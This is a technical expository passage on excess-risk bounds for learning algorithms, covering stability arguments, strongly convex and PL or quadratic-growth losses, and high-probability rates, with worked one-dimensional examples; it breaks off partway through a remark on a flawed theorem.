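# Excess-risk bounds for learning algorithms that reach only local minima

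## Excess risk, stability and the difficulty with local minima

The excess risk of a trained model is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss that any setting of the same parameters could reach. It is a central quantity of statistical learning theory, but no training algorithm can compute it, because the algorithm has only a finite sample from the data distribution. An excess-risk bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the excess risk in terms of the number of training examples n and the number of parameters d, under some assumptions about the loss.

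The theory of excess risk is well developed for convex losses, whose graph is a single bowl. Neural networks and many older models have nonconvex losses, often with several valleys. Ge, Huang and colleagues point out in *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) that minimising a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general. The best valley may be hard to find among many, and even the bottom of some valley may be hard to find among saddle points, which are flat without being minima. Theorems about nonconvex training therefore usually guarantee only a local minimum, a point that no small change of the parameters improves. They don't establish that this point predicts well on new data. In *Characterization of Excess Risk for Locally Strongly Convex Population Risk*, Yi, Wang and Ma (2020) proved an excess-risk bound for any algorithm that approaches local minima, provided that the expected loss curves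 upwards in every direction around each of its own local minima.

### Splitting the excess risk

Let z be an example from an unknown distribution, w a vector of d parameters and f(w,z) the loss of w on z. The population risk R(w) = E f(w,z) is the expected loss on a new example. The empirical risk R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w,z_i) is the average loss on the training sample S = (z_1, …, z_n). An algorithm A turns S into parameters A(S). Write w_pop for a minimiser of R and w_emp for a minimiser of R_S. Then:

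- excess risk = R(A(S)) − R(w_pop)
- generalisation gap = R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))
- optimisation error = R_S(A(S)) − R_S(w_emp)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns w_emp, so its optimisation error is zero. For a nonconvex loss, ERM is mostly a theoretical tool, because nobody knows how to carry it out efficiently in general.

To connect the three quantities, add and subtract terms until the excess risk becomes a sum of four differences:

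R(A(S)) − R(w_pop)
= [R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))]
+ [R_S(A(S)) − R_S(w_emp)]
+ [R_S(w_emp) − R_S(w_pop)]
+ [R_S(w_pop) − R(w_pop)].

The top bracket is the generalisation gap and the next is the optimisation error. The bracket R_S(w_emp) − R_S(w_pop) is never positive, because w_emp minimises R_S. The last bracket averages to zero over random samples, because w_pop does not depend on the sample. Taking expectations leaves

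E[excess risk] ≤ E[optimisation error] + E[generalisation gap].

The inequality is loose because it drops the negative bracket. For example, suppose we estimate a mean using f(w,z) = (w − z)^2/2, where z has variance σ^2. ERM returns the sample average. Its expected excess risk is σ^2/(2n) and its expected gap is σ^2/n, so the bound is too large by a factor of two. This looseness is acceptable because the inequality lets us treat optimisation and generalisation separately.

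### Stability

Optimisation theory supplies bounds on the optimisation error. The gap is harder, because A(S) depends on the same examples that enter R_S. One way round this is to ask how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a notion due to Bousquet and Elisseeff. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for all samples S and S' that differ in one example and for every z,

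E_A[f(A(S),z) − f(A(S'),z)] ≤ ε,

where E_A averages over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. Since S and S' can trade places, the same limit holds for the absolute value.

Stability bounds the expected gap, and the proof takes a few lines. Draw a fresh example z_i' for each i, and let S^(i) be the sample S with z_i' in place of z_i. The examples all come independently from one distribution, so the pair (S, z_i) behaves exactly like the pair (S^(i), z_i'). Hence E f(A(S),z_i) = E f(A(S^(i)),z_i'), and averaging over i gives

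E R_S(A(S)) = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S^(i)),z_i').

The example z_i' is also new to A(S), which never saw it, so

E R(A(S)) = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S),z_i').

Subtracting one line from the other gives the expected gap as an average of terms E[f(A(S),z_i') − f(A(S^(i)),z_i')], where the two samples in each term differ in a single example. Each term is at most ε, so the expected gap is too.

The proof only needs the change in loss on average over samples. Yi and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition of stability, which still takes the worst case over z but treats S and S' as random. This allows the algorithm to be very unstable on some samples, provided they are rare.

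Even when the expected gap is ε, the gap on a particular sample can be large. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) gives the sharpest high-probability bound for deterministic algorithms with losses between 0 and M: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times ε log(1/δ) + M √(log(1/δ)/n). Earlier bounds had an extra factor of log n. Even with perfect stability, the term in M remains and shrinks only like 1/√n, while the expected gap can be far smaller.

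### A loss with two basins

A single parameter is enough to show what goes wrong when there are several minima. Take

f(w,z) = (w^2 − 1)^2/4 − zw,

where z is a random number with mean 0.1. The population risk is R(w) = (w^2 − 1)^2/4 − 0.1w, a double well that tilts slightly to the right. Its slope w^3 − w − 0.1 vanishes at three points. Two of them are local minima, w ≈ −0.946 and w ≈ 1.047, and between them lies a hump at w ≈ −0.101. The right-hand minimum is the global one. The left-hand minimum is spurious, meaning local but not global, and its excess risk is about 0.20.

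The sample affects training only through its mean m, since the empirical risk is R_S(w) = (w^2 − 1)^2/4 − mw. When m is close to 0.1, the empirical risk has nearly the same two minima as the population risk.

If gradient descent starts from w = −0.1, close to the hump, and takes small steps, it moves right when m is above 0.099 and left when m is below, because the slope of R_S there is 0.099 − m. Two samples that differ in one example out of a million can have means on opposite sides of 0.099. Gradient descent then ends near 1.047 on one sample and near −0.946 on the other, and the losses of the two models on a new example z differ by about 2|z|, however large n is. Exact ERM is unstable in the same way at m = 0, where the global minimum of R_S jumps from one basin to the other. Yi and colleagues give this instability as the reason their argument for convex losses does not carry over. With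 a single basin, the minimisers for S and S' both lie close to the minimiser of the population risk and hence close to each other, but with several basins they can be far apart.

Starting at w = −0.5 avoids that instability, since nearly every large sample then leads to the left-hand minimum. But that minimum is a poor one. The gap at a point w is (m − 0.1)w, which tends to zero as n grows, so the model performs about as well on new data as it did in training, but its excess risk stays at about 0.20. This loss is optimisation error, so more data cannot remove it and stability does not affect it. The general bound of Yi and colleagues includes it as a separate term, the empirical risk at the local minimum near the algorithm's output minus the lowest empirical risk. They remark that the term seems necessary for an algorithm with no guarantee of finding the global minimum.

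### Conditions on the shape of the risk

Every theorem that overcomes these difficulties assumes something about the shape of the risk. In the table, g is a differentiable function (twice differentiable where curvature is used), ∇g is its gradient and g_min is its lowest value. We write c(w) for the smallest eigenvalue at w of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This is the curvature in the direction in which g curves upwards least, and in one dimension it is g''(w). The constants λ, μ, γ, τ and r are positive.

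| Condition | Formula | Example in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | g(u) ≥ g(v) + ⟨∇g(v), u − v⟩ for all u, v | w^4 |
| Strong convexity | g(u) ≥ g(v) + ⟨∇g(v), u − v⟩ + (λ/2)‖u − v‖^2 for all u, v | w^2, with λ = 2 |
| Local strong convexity | c(w) ≥ λ at every local minimum w | the two-basin risk, with λ = 1.68 |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) | ½‖∇g(w)‖^2 ≥ μ(g(w) − g_min) for all w | w^2 + 3 sin^2(w) |
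| Quadratic growth (QG) | g(w) − g_min ≥ (μ/2) × (distance from w to the nearest global minimiser)^2 for all w | the two-basin risk, with μ = 0.09 |
| Strict saddle | at every w: ‖∇g(w)‖ ≥ τ, or c(w) ≤ −γ, or w is within r of a local minimum around which g is λ-strongly convex out to distance 2r | the two-basin risk |
| Second-order stationary point | ‖∇g(w)‖ ≤ τ and c(w) ≥ −γ; in the exact version both thresholds are zero | w = 0 for g(w) = w^3 |

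Local strong convexity is required only at the minima, but if the Hessian changes gradually, the curvature stays positive in a small ball around each one.

For functions whose gradient changes gradually, strong convexity implies PL and PL implies QG, as Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) explain in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their 2016 article about the condition. For convex functions, PL and QG are equivalent. Without convexity, QG does not imply PL, and the difference matters for training. Under PL, every stationary point is a global minimum, because setting ∇g(w) = 0 in the PL formula forces g(w) = g_min. A function that satisfies QG can still have spurious minima, as the two-basin risk does at −0.946. Convexity alone excludes spurious minima, but a convex function can be so flat near its minimum that it fails strong convexity, PL and QG, as w^4 does.

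Strong convexity implies local strong convexity, but neither local strong convexity nor PL implies the other. The two-basin risk is locally strongly convex without being PL. The function w_1^2/2 of two parameters is PL, but its minima are degenerate because it is flat along w_2, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue there. Local strong convexity limits the shape of each basin, but not how many basins there are or how much they differ in depth.

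The strict saddle property implies local strong convexity and also constrains the rest of the landscape. A function that Karimi and colleagues use to separate QG from PL shows the difference. Its slope is w(w − 2)^2/(w^2 + 1). The only local minimum is at 0, with curvature 4, so local strong convexity holds. At w = 2, both slope and curvature vanish, and gradient descent with small steps from the right converges to that point, where the function is 0.84 above its minimum. This point is an exact second-order stationary point but not a local minimum. The strict saddle property excludes such points. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) notes that if all saddle points are strict, the exact second-order stationary points are precisely the local minima. This is useful because algorithms can find approximate second-order stationary points quickly. According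 to *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017), gradient descent with small random perturbations finds them in almost the same time that plain gradient descent needs to reach a point with a small gradient.

"Strict saddle" has two definitions, and theorems that rest on different ones are easy to confuse. Ge and colleagues allow any number of local minima of any quality, and the table uses their definition. *Fast Rates for Empirical Risk Minimization of Strict Saddle Problems* (Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) also requires that no local minimum be spurious, which excludes the two-basin risk. Yi and colleagues do not require this. They require that c(w) be at least λ in absolute value wherever the gradient is small, and that the gradient not be small on the boundary of the parameter set.

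### The baseline, and what a fast rate is worth

The classical bound on the gap does not depend on the algorithm or the landscape. It rests on uniform convergence, meaning that R_S(w) is within ε of R(w) for all w at once. Suppose the parameters lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate as w moves. Then every w is within ε of some point in a grid of roughly (1/ε)^d points. At any one grid point, the average of n losses differs from its expectation by more than ε with probability of order exp(−nε^2). The sum of these probabilities over the grid is small once n exceeds about d log(1/ε)/ε^2. Solving for ε gives a gap of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, states the bound without assuming convexity and proves that uniform convergence cannot give a better one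 in the worst case.

This baseline already accounts for instability between basins, since it covers every point an algorithm might return, but it can be too large to be useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n = 10,000 it is 0.1 when d = 100 and 1 when d = 10,000. A bound of 1 is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1.

Some dependence on dimension is real, even for convex losses. Feldman's example uses a set of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors, no two of them close together. Each training example corresponds to a random half of the set, and its loss is 1 at the vectors in that half and 1/2 at the others. With at most d/6 examples, there is a better than even chance that some vector lies in none of the sampled halves. That vector has the lowest possible empirical risk, 1/2, but a population risk of 3/4. The origin also minimises the empirical risk and has no excess risk, so a suitable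 choice among minimisers would avoid overfitting here. But Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a learnable convex problem in which, with a sample size linear in d, the empirical minimiser is likely to be unique and to overfit.

The √(d/n) bound is too pessimistic for convex ERM. In *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved an excess-risk bound of order d/n + 1/√n up to logarithms, which matches Feldman's lower bound for ERM. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is 0.02 instead of 0.1. Yi and colleagues cite Feldman for a lower bound of order √(d/n) on general convex problems, but that bound applies to uniform convergence, not to ERM. This does not affect their comparison for nonconvex losses, where √(d/n) is the standard general bound.

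Dimension aside, theorems in this area typically give a rate of either 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the number of examples. At n = 10,000 these are 0.01 and 0.0001, and 1/√n would take 100 million examples to reach 0.0001. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz follow custom in calling 1/n rates "fast rates", and Carmon and colleagues explain intuitively how they can arise. It takes about 1/ε^2 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one with probability 1/2 − ε, but only about 1/ε to tell probability ε from 2ε, because a rare event has little variance. For a fast rate, something about the problem must make the noise shrink as the model gets close to the best one. The usual candidate is curvature around the minimum.

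Large constants can cancel the advantage of a faster rate. For example, a bound of 1000/n is 0.1 at n = 10,000, ten times larger than 1/√n, and it is the smaller of the two only when n exceeds one million.

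## Strongly convex losses: where the 1/n rate comes from

In the two-basin example, replacing one training example could move the trained parameter from one basin to the other. A strongly convex loss has a single basin whose sides rise at least quadratically, so replacing one of n examples can move its minimum only by a distance of order 1/n. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2009) derived an excess-risk bound from this in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, using a stability argument that goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff.

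### One example barely moves the minimiser

Suppose that f(w,z) is λ-strongly convex in w for every z. Suppose also that it is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving w by a distance D changes the loss by at most LD. The parameters lie in a closed, bounded convex set. Let S contain z_i where S' contains z_i', with all other examples equal. Let v minimise R_S, let v' minimise R_S', and write D for the distance between them. Then

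R_S(v') − R_S(v) = [R_S'(v') − R_S'(v)]
+ (1/n)[f(v',z_i) − f(v,z_i)]
+ (1/n)[f(v,z_i') − f(v',z_i')].

The bracket with R_S' is at most zero, because v' minimises R_S'. Each difference in f is at most LD, so the right-hand side is at most 2LD/n. The left-hand side is at least λD^2/2, because R_S is strongly convex and v is its minimiser. Hence D ≤ 4L/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most 4L^2/(λn).

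So ERM is uniformly stable with ε = 4L^2/(λn). Its optimisation error is zero, which leaves only the generalisation gap:

E[R(w_emp) − R(w_pop)] ≤ 4L^2/(λn).

Applying strong convexity to R_S' as well as R_S halves the bound to 2L^2/(λn). A loss can be both λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz only on a set of diameter at most 2L/λ, so even parameters picked without any data have excess risk of at most 2L^2/λ, and training on n examples divides this limit by n.

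The proof uses strong convexity only for the inequality R_S(v') − R_S(v) ≥ λD^2/2, which is quadratic growth around a unique minimiser. The two-basin loss violates this inequality when the sample mean is zero and R_S has two global minimisers.

### Estimating a mean

In the earlier example of mean estimation, with f(w,z) = (w − z)^2/2, the expected excess risk of ERM is 1/(2n) when z has variance 1. The sample mean is off by about 1/√n, but the risk is flat at its minimum and rises with the square of the error, so the excess risk shrinks at the rate 1/n.

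To compare this with the theorem, let z be 1 or −1 with equal probability and keep w between −1 and 1. Then λ = 1 and L = 2, so the bound is 16/n, or 8/n with the better constant. Both bounds have the correct 1/n rate, but they are 32 and 16 times too large, respectively. With d such coordinates, the true value becomes d/(2n). The theorem's bound does not contain d explicitly, but L^2 is now 4d, so the bound also grows linearly with d.

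Without curvature the same amount of noise costs far more. Take the linear loss f(w,z) = −zw on the same interval, with z = ±1 and mean 1/√n. The best w is 1, while ERM picks whichever end of the interval matches the sign of the sample mean. For large n, that sign is wrong with probability of about 0.16, and a wrong sign costs 2/√n, so the expected excess risk is about 0.32/√n. At n = 10,000 this is 0.0032, against 0.00005 for the squared loss. (For any fixed nonzero mean, the chance of a wrong sign falls exponentially in n. The 1/√n rate describes the hardest distribution at each sample size.)

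### Too little curvature

In high dimensions, ERM can do much worse than this on convex losses without curvature. In Feldman's random-halves construction, some empirical minimiser is likely to have an excess risk of 1/4 as long as n ≤ d/6. More generally, guaranteeing an excess risk of ε for every empirical minimiser takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, so no dimension-free bound can cover all ERMs on all convex Lipschitz losses. The excess risk can still be 1/128 in a smooth version of the construction, and an ℓ1 penalty doesn't fix the problem either. If the losses have a bounded range but no Lipschitz bound, ERM can fail in two dimensions at any sample size.

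The lower bound does not rule out learning by other methods. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖^2 to the empirical risk. If the parameters lie in a ball of radius B, the penalty increases the risk by at most λB^2/2 and makes the minimiser stable at order L^2/(λn). These two terms are of the same order when λ is about L/(B√n), and the excess risk is then of order LB/√n in any dimension. This is consistent with Feldman's result because the penalised minimiser is generally not a minimiser of R_S.

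A very small λ does not prevent overfitting. Burla and Livni's problem, whose only empirical minimiser overfits, is strongly convex with λ = n^(−3/2) in 6n dimensions. For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), they prove a lower bound of order 1/(λn^(3/2)), which is a factor of √n below the upper bound of order 1/(λn) from the stability proof.

Another example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that stability can succeed where uniform convergence fails completely. Each training example masks about half the coordinates of w at random, and the loss is the length of the unmasked part plus (λ/2)‖w‖^2. With 2^n coordinates, there is probably at least one that all n examples mask. The unit vector along that coordinate has an empirical risk of λ/2 but a population risk of λ/2 + 1/2. This gap of 1/2 does not shrink as n grows, so uniform convergence fails. ERM nevertheless returns w = 0, the population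 minimiser.

The example also shows how accurately one must minimise the empirical risk. A move of length t along the masked coordinate raises the empirical risk by λt^2/2 and the population risk by t/2 + λt^2/2. An optimisation error of ρ can therefore produce an excess risk of √(ρ/(2λ)) + ρ. In general, ρ adds at most L√(2ρ/λ) to the bound for exact ERM. For this inequality alone to give a 1/n rate, ρ must be of order 1/n^2. With L = λ = 1 and n = 10,000, an error of 5 × 10^(−9) adds 1/n to the bound. The square root arises because we have assumed only that the output has low empirical risk. If the algorithm has a stability guarantee of its own, its optimisation error enters the bound linearly.

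### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues proved such guarantees for SGD by comparing two runs, one on S and one on S', that start from the same point and use the same randomly chosen positions in the sample. They assume the loss is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, where β-smooth means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved.

At each step, the two runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. If the loss is convex and the step size α_t is at most 2/β, this step cannot increase the distance between the runs. In one dimension the reason is easy to see: the map w − α_t f'(w) has slope 1 − α_t f''(w), which lies between −1 and 1. With probability 1/n the runs use the two examples that differ, and the distance grows by at most 2α_t L. Adding up the expected growth over T steps and multiplying by L gives

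ε ≤ (2L^2/n)(α_1 + … + α_T).

The bound grows with training time because each visit to the changed example can push the two runs further apart, and a merely convex loss need not pull them back together. For the linear loss −zw on the whole real line, with z = ±1, the bound is exact because each visit to an example that flips from 1 to −1 adds 2α_t to the distance between the runs. But optimisation error usually falls with more training. One pass with steps of 1/√n balances the bound and the optimisation error, both at order 1/√n.

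Confining the parameters to a ball stops them from drifting apart indefinitely, but long training can still cause overfitting. Burla and Livni prove that, for gradient descent with T steps of size α on convex losses that need not be smooth, the gap can reach order √(αT/n^(3/2)) even in the unit ball. Gradient descent can thus overfit by a constant amount once αT is of order n^(3/2).

When the loss is strongly convex, a step on an example that both datasets share brings the two SGD runs closer together. For a constant step size α ≤ 1/β, the expected distance between the runs after each step is at most (1 − αλ) times its previous value plus 2αL/n. The contraction and the added term balance at a distance of 2L/(λn), so SGD has stability 2L^2/(λn) however long it runs. The sharper ERM argument gives the same constant.

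Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, might speed up training but worsen generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bound this effect for smooth convex losses. A momentum parameter θ below 1 worsens their stability bound by a factor of order (1 − θ)^(−3/2), and the excess risk can still be of order 1/√n. The factor does not depend on n, but it is about 32 at θ = 0.9 and 1,000 at θ = 0.99. They also drop the Lipschitz assumption, which fails for squared loss on an unbounded set. Instead, they use the fact that a smooth nonnegative loss has a small gradient wherever its value is small.

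For nonconvex losses, a step on a shared example can itself drive the runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + α_t β. With constant steps these factors compound exponentially. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the steps shrink as c/t, which slows the growth between steps t_0 and T to about (T/t_0)^(βc). They also use the fact that SGD probably does not meet the changed example for some time: the chance that it does so within the first t_0 steps is at most t_0/n. For losses between 0 and 1, choosing t_0 to balance these two effects gives

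ε ≤ constant × T^(βc/(βc+1))/n.

If βc = 1, this is of order 1/√n after one pass over the data, and it becomes uninformative after about n^2 steps.

Such steps may be too small to train the model. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, point out that provable convergence, even to an approximate critical point, may take exponentially many of them. The sizes of the first T steps add up to only about c log T. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with steps c/t reduces the distance to the minimum roughly like T^(−λc). If c = 1/β and λ = β/100, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 10^100 steps. If c = 1/λ instead, with the earliest steps capped, the distance shrinks like 1/T. But then βc = 100, and after one pass over 10,000 examples the factor T^(βc/(βc+1))/n is about 0.9, which is too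 large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1.

Even where the nonconvex bound is small, it limits only the generalisation gap, so SGD can still settle in a poor basin.

### From the average sample to almost every sample

All these bounds hold on average over training samples. For strongly convex ERM, Markov's inequality then implies that the excess risk is at most 4L^2/(δλn) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. At 99% confidence, this is 100 times the bound on the average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ, but left the question open.

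The corresponding question about the generalisation gap is older. For an ε-uniformly stable algorithm with losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff observed in 2002 that changing one example alters the gap by order ε + M/n. Treating the n examples as independent sources of such changes gives a gap of order √n times as much, or ε√n + M/√n. The first term is √n times ε, the bound on the expected gap. Feldman and Vondrák improved this term in 2018 and again in 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy did so in 2020. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen later removed the last factor of log n.

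The table gives the stability term of each bound for n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants. Every bound also has a sampling term M√(log(1/δ)/n), which is 0.021 for these values.

| Bound | Stability term | If ε = 1/√n | If ε = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 | 0.021 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(Mε log(1/δ)) | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε log n log(n/δ) | 1.3 | 0.013 |
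| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | ε log n log(1/δ) | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε log(1/δ) | 0.046 | 0.00046 |

The column for ε = 1/√n is relevant to penalised ERM and one pass of convex SGD, because both have stability of that order. The 2002 bound is useless there. The 2019 bound has a better rate than the 2018 bound for large n, but it is larger at this sample size.

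The improvement comes from treating two sources of error separately. One is the ordinary sampling error of the loss averaged over all possible training samples, which accounts for the term in M. The other is a sum of n weakly dependent terms. Term i averages to zero over the other examples when z_i is fixed, and over z_i when the other examples are fixed. Each term can be as large as √n ε, and if they all had the same sign, their average could be that large too, as in the 2002 bound. Because each term averages to zero in both ways, the terms mostly cancel and their average is only of order ε. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had grouped the examples into blocks of doubling size, which added error to the bound at each of about log n levels. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen instead treat all pairs of examples together. They also construct stable algorithms whose gap matches their bound up to a constant,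 so uniform stability and bounded losses alone cannot improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

The sampling term still shrinks only like 1/√n, which would rule out the fast rate if it carried over to the excess risk. In the mean-estimation example with normally distributed z, much of this noise comes from the average of z_i^2/2, which is the same for every w and so does not affect which w is best. Only the noise in the difference f(w,z) − f(w_pop,z) matters. By the Lipschitz condition, the variance of this difference is at most L^2‖w − w_pop‖^2, and by strong convexity this is at most 2L^2/λ times the excess risk of w. Such a bound on the variance is called a Bernstein condition. If w has excess risk x, averaging over n examples leaves noise of about √(2L^2x/(λn)). This is large enough to make w appear as good as w_pop only if x is at most about 2L^2/(λn).

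Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, combined this condition with stability to prove that strongly convex ERM has excess risk of order L^2 log n log(1/δ)/(λn) with probability at least 1 − δ. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the log n here too, which settles the question from 2009 without assuming smoothness or a limit on the dimension. With L = λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.04, while their bound is log(1/δ)/n ≈ 0.00046 times a constant that does not depend on the problem. Their proof needs only quadratic growth of the empirical risk around its set of minimisers, and they have separate results under the PL condition.

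## Global growth conditions: training that ends at a global minimum

The stability proof for strongly convex losses needed only quadratic growth around a unique minimiser. Charles and Papailiopoulos drop convexity and instead assume that R_S satisfies the PL condition with the same constant μ for every sample S. An algorithm that reaches a point with zero gradient then has no optimisation error. This approach works for any algorithm that converges, whereas Hardt and colleagues followed SGD step by step. The stability bound has one term for how far from a global minimiser the algorithm stops, and another for how far the minimiser moves when one training example changes.

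### How far the minimiser moves

Suppose a point lies at distance D from the nearest minimiser of R_S. PL implies QG with the same constant, so R_S at that point is at least μD^2/2 above its minimum. By the PL inequality, the gradient there has norm at least μD, so a point with a small gradient must be close to a minimiser.

Now let v' minimise R_S', where S' differs from S only in having z_i' in place of z_i. The gradient of R_S' vanishes at v', which leaves

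∇R_S(v') = (1/n)[∇f(v',z_i) − ∇f(v',z_i')].

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, each gradient on the right has length at most L, so the left side has length at most 2L/n. Hence R_S has a minimiser v within 2L/(μn) of v', and the losses of v and v' on any example differ by at most 2L^2/(μn). This is the same constant as in the better of the two arguments for strongly convex ERM.

A real algorithm stops short of the minimiser. If it stops within distance r of the minimiser on both samples, the stability bound becomes 2L^2/(μn) + 2Lr. When we know only that the optimisation error is at most ρ, QG gives r ≤ √(2ρ/μ). When we know that the gradient has length at most g, the argument above gives r ≤ g/μ.

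Charles and Papailiopoulos use this to calculate how many steps several algorithms need for stability of order 1/n, but their counts are too low. They require an optimisation error of order L^2/(μn), which guarantees stability only of order 1/√n. Guaranteeing stability of order 1/n requires an error of order 1/n^2, as with strongly convex losses. Correcting this roughly doubles the number of steps for gradient descent, because its error shrinks geometrically. For SGD, the number rises from order n to order n^2, up to logarithms.

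### Which minimiser the algorithm picks

The argument shows that R_S has some minimiser close to v', but not that the algorithm finds it when training on S. A PL function can have a whole curve of global minimisers, and two runs may end far apart on it. The uniform stability theorem therefore assumes that the minimiser the algorithm approaches on S is the one nearest to the minimiser it approaches on S'. This holds if every sample has a unique minimiser, but Charles and Papailiopoulos themselves call the assumption "extremely strict" and say that it generally fails when there are infinitely many minimisers. A penalty that singles out one minimiser might help, but they leave designing one for general nonconvex losses as an open problem.

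They also prove a weaker form of stability without the assumption. Instead of replacing z_i, they delete it, and they compare the two models only on z_i. Let S_−i be the sample without z_i, let v minimise R_S and let u minimise the empirical risk R_−i on S_−i. Since f(w,z_i) = nR_S(w) − (n − 1)R_−i(w),

f(u,z_i) − f(v,z_i) = n[R_S(u) − R_S(v)] + (n − 1)[R_−i(v) − R_−i(u)].

The gradient of R_S at u has length at most L/n, so by PL the first bracket is at most L^2/(2μn^2). Likewise, the second is at most L^2/(2μ(n − 1)^2). The whole difference is therefore at most L^2/(μ(n − 1)), half the bound that Charles and Papailiopoulos state. This holds whichever global minimisers the algorithm picks, because both brackets compare values of the risk, which are the same at all global minimisers.

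This weaker stability is enough to bound the expected excess risk of ERM. Since u does not depend on z_i, the expected value of f(u,z_i) is the expected population risk of ERM on n − 1 examples. The average of f(v,z_i) over i is the lowest empirical risk on S, and its expectation is at most R(w_pop). So under PL, every ERM rule has expected excess risk at most L^2/(μn), however it chooses among the minimisers.

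The high-probability bound is much weaker than the bound in expectation. For losses between 0 and 1 with L = μ = 1 and n = 10,000, Charles and Papailiopoulos's bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.35 at 99% confidence, while the bound on the expected excess risk is 0.0001.

### Quadratic growth

Charles and Papailiopoulos obtain a slower rate under QG than under PL. If the loss lies between 0 and c, replacing one example changes the empirical risk at any point by at most c/n. If v' minimises R_S', then R_S(v') is within 2c/n of the minimum of R_S, so by QG v' is within 2√(c/(μn)) of a minimiser of R_S. With the same assumption about selection, the stability is 2L√(c/(μn)). For n = 10,000 and all constants equal to 1, this is 0.02, compared with 0.0002 under PL.

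The slower rate comes from the proof, not from QG. The theorem already assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, so if v and v' are a distance D apart, we can replace 2c/n with 2LD/n. Comparing this with μD^2/2 gives D ≤ 4L/(μn), the same bound as for strongly convex losses.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen apply the same estimate to whole sets of minimisers and so avoid the selection assumption. If every R_S satisfies QG with constant μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ any output with optimisation error ρ has excess risk of at most

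1310 L^2 log(e^2/δ)/(μn) + L√(2ρ/μ).

The constant in the bound with the logarithm is large. With L = μ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 0.87. For the same values under PL, applying Markov's inequality to the expected excess risk of a given ERM rule gives 0.01, and the bound with the logarithm is smaller only when δ is below about 1 in 15,000. That bound is useful for its rate and because it covers all minimisers at once.

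Requiring the same μ for every sample excludes the two-basin loss from the first section. That loss satisfies QG for each sample mean m, but when m is small and positive, the left-hand minimum is about 2 away from the right-hand one and only about 2m higher. The QG constant is then at most about m, so no positive μ works for all samples if m can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Rates near 1/n^2

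Mean estimation with fixed noise has an excess risk of order 1/n, so a faster rate is possible only when the noise is low. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, obtained such a rate for losses that are strongly convex, Lipschitz, nonnegative and β-smooth. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound on the excess risk of ERM is of order

R(w_pop) log(1/δ)/n + log^2(n) log^2(1/δ)/n^2.

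If the lowest population risk R(w_pop) is of order 1/n, the bound is of order 1/n^2 up to logarithmic factors. Projected gradient descent achieves the same rate after about log n steps, and SGD after about n^2. Earlier bounds of this order required n to be at least proportional to the dimension d.

The improvement comes from working with gradients instead of losses. Under PL for the population risk, the excess risk of w is at most ‖∇R(w)‖^2/(2μ). If the empirical gradient is zero at w, then ∇R(w) equals the difference between the population and empirical gradients. This difference comes from the instability of the trained model, which is of order 1/n for strongly convex losses, and from sampling noise, which is of order √(E‖∇f(w,z)‖^2/n). A nonnegative smooth loss has a small gradient wherever its value is small, so when R(w_pop) is of order 1/n, the sampling noise is also of order 1/n. Squaring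 the sum of the two terms gives an excess-risk bound of order 1/n^2.

The theorem requires a large sample, with n ≥ 16(β/μ)^2 log(6/δ), which is about a million examples when β/μ = 100 and δ = 0.01.

A later version, *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n^2)* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces strong convexity with the PL condition. Its theorem on ERM assumes PL for both the population and the empirical risk and allows the parameters to be restricted to a set. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that this theorem is false as stated. The theorem's proof has two faults.

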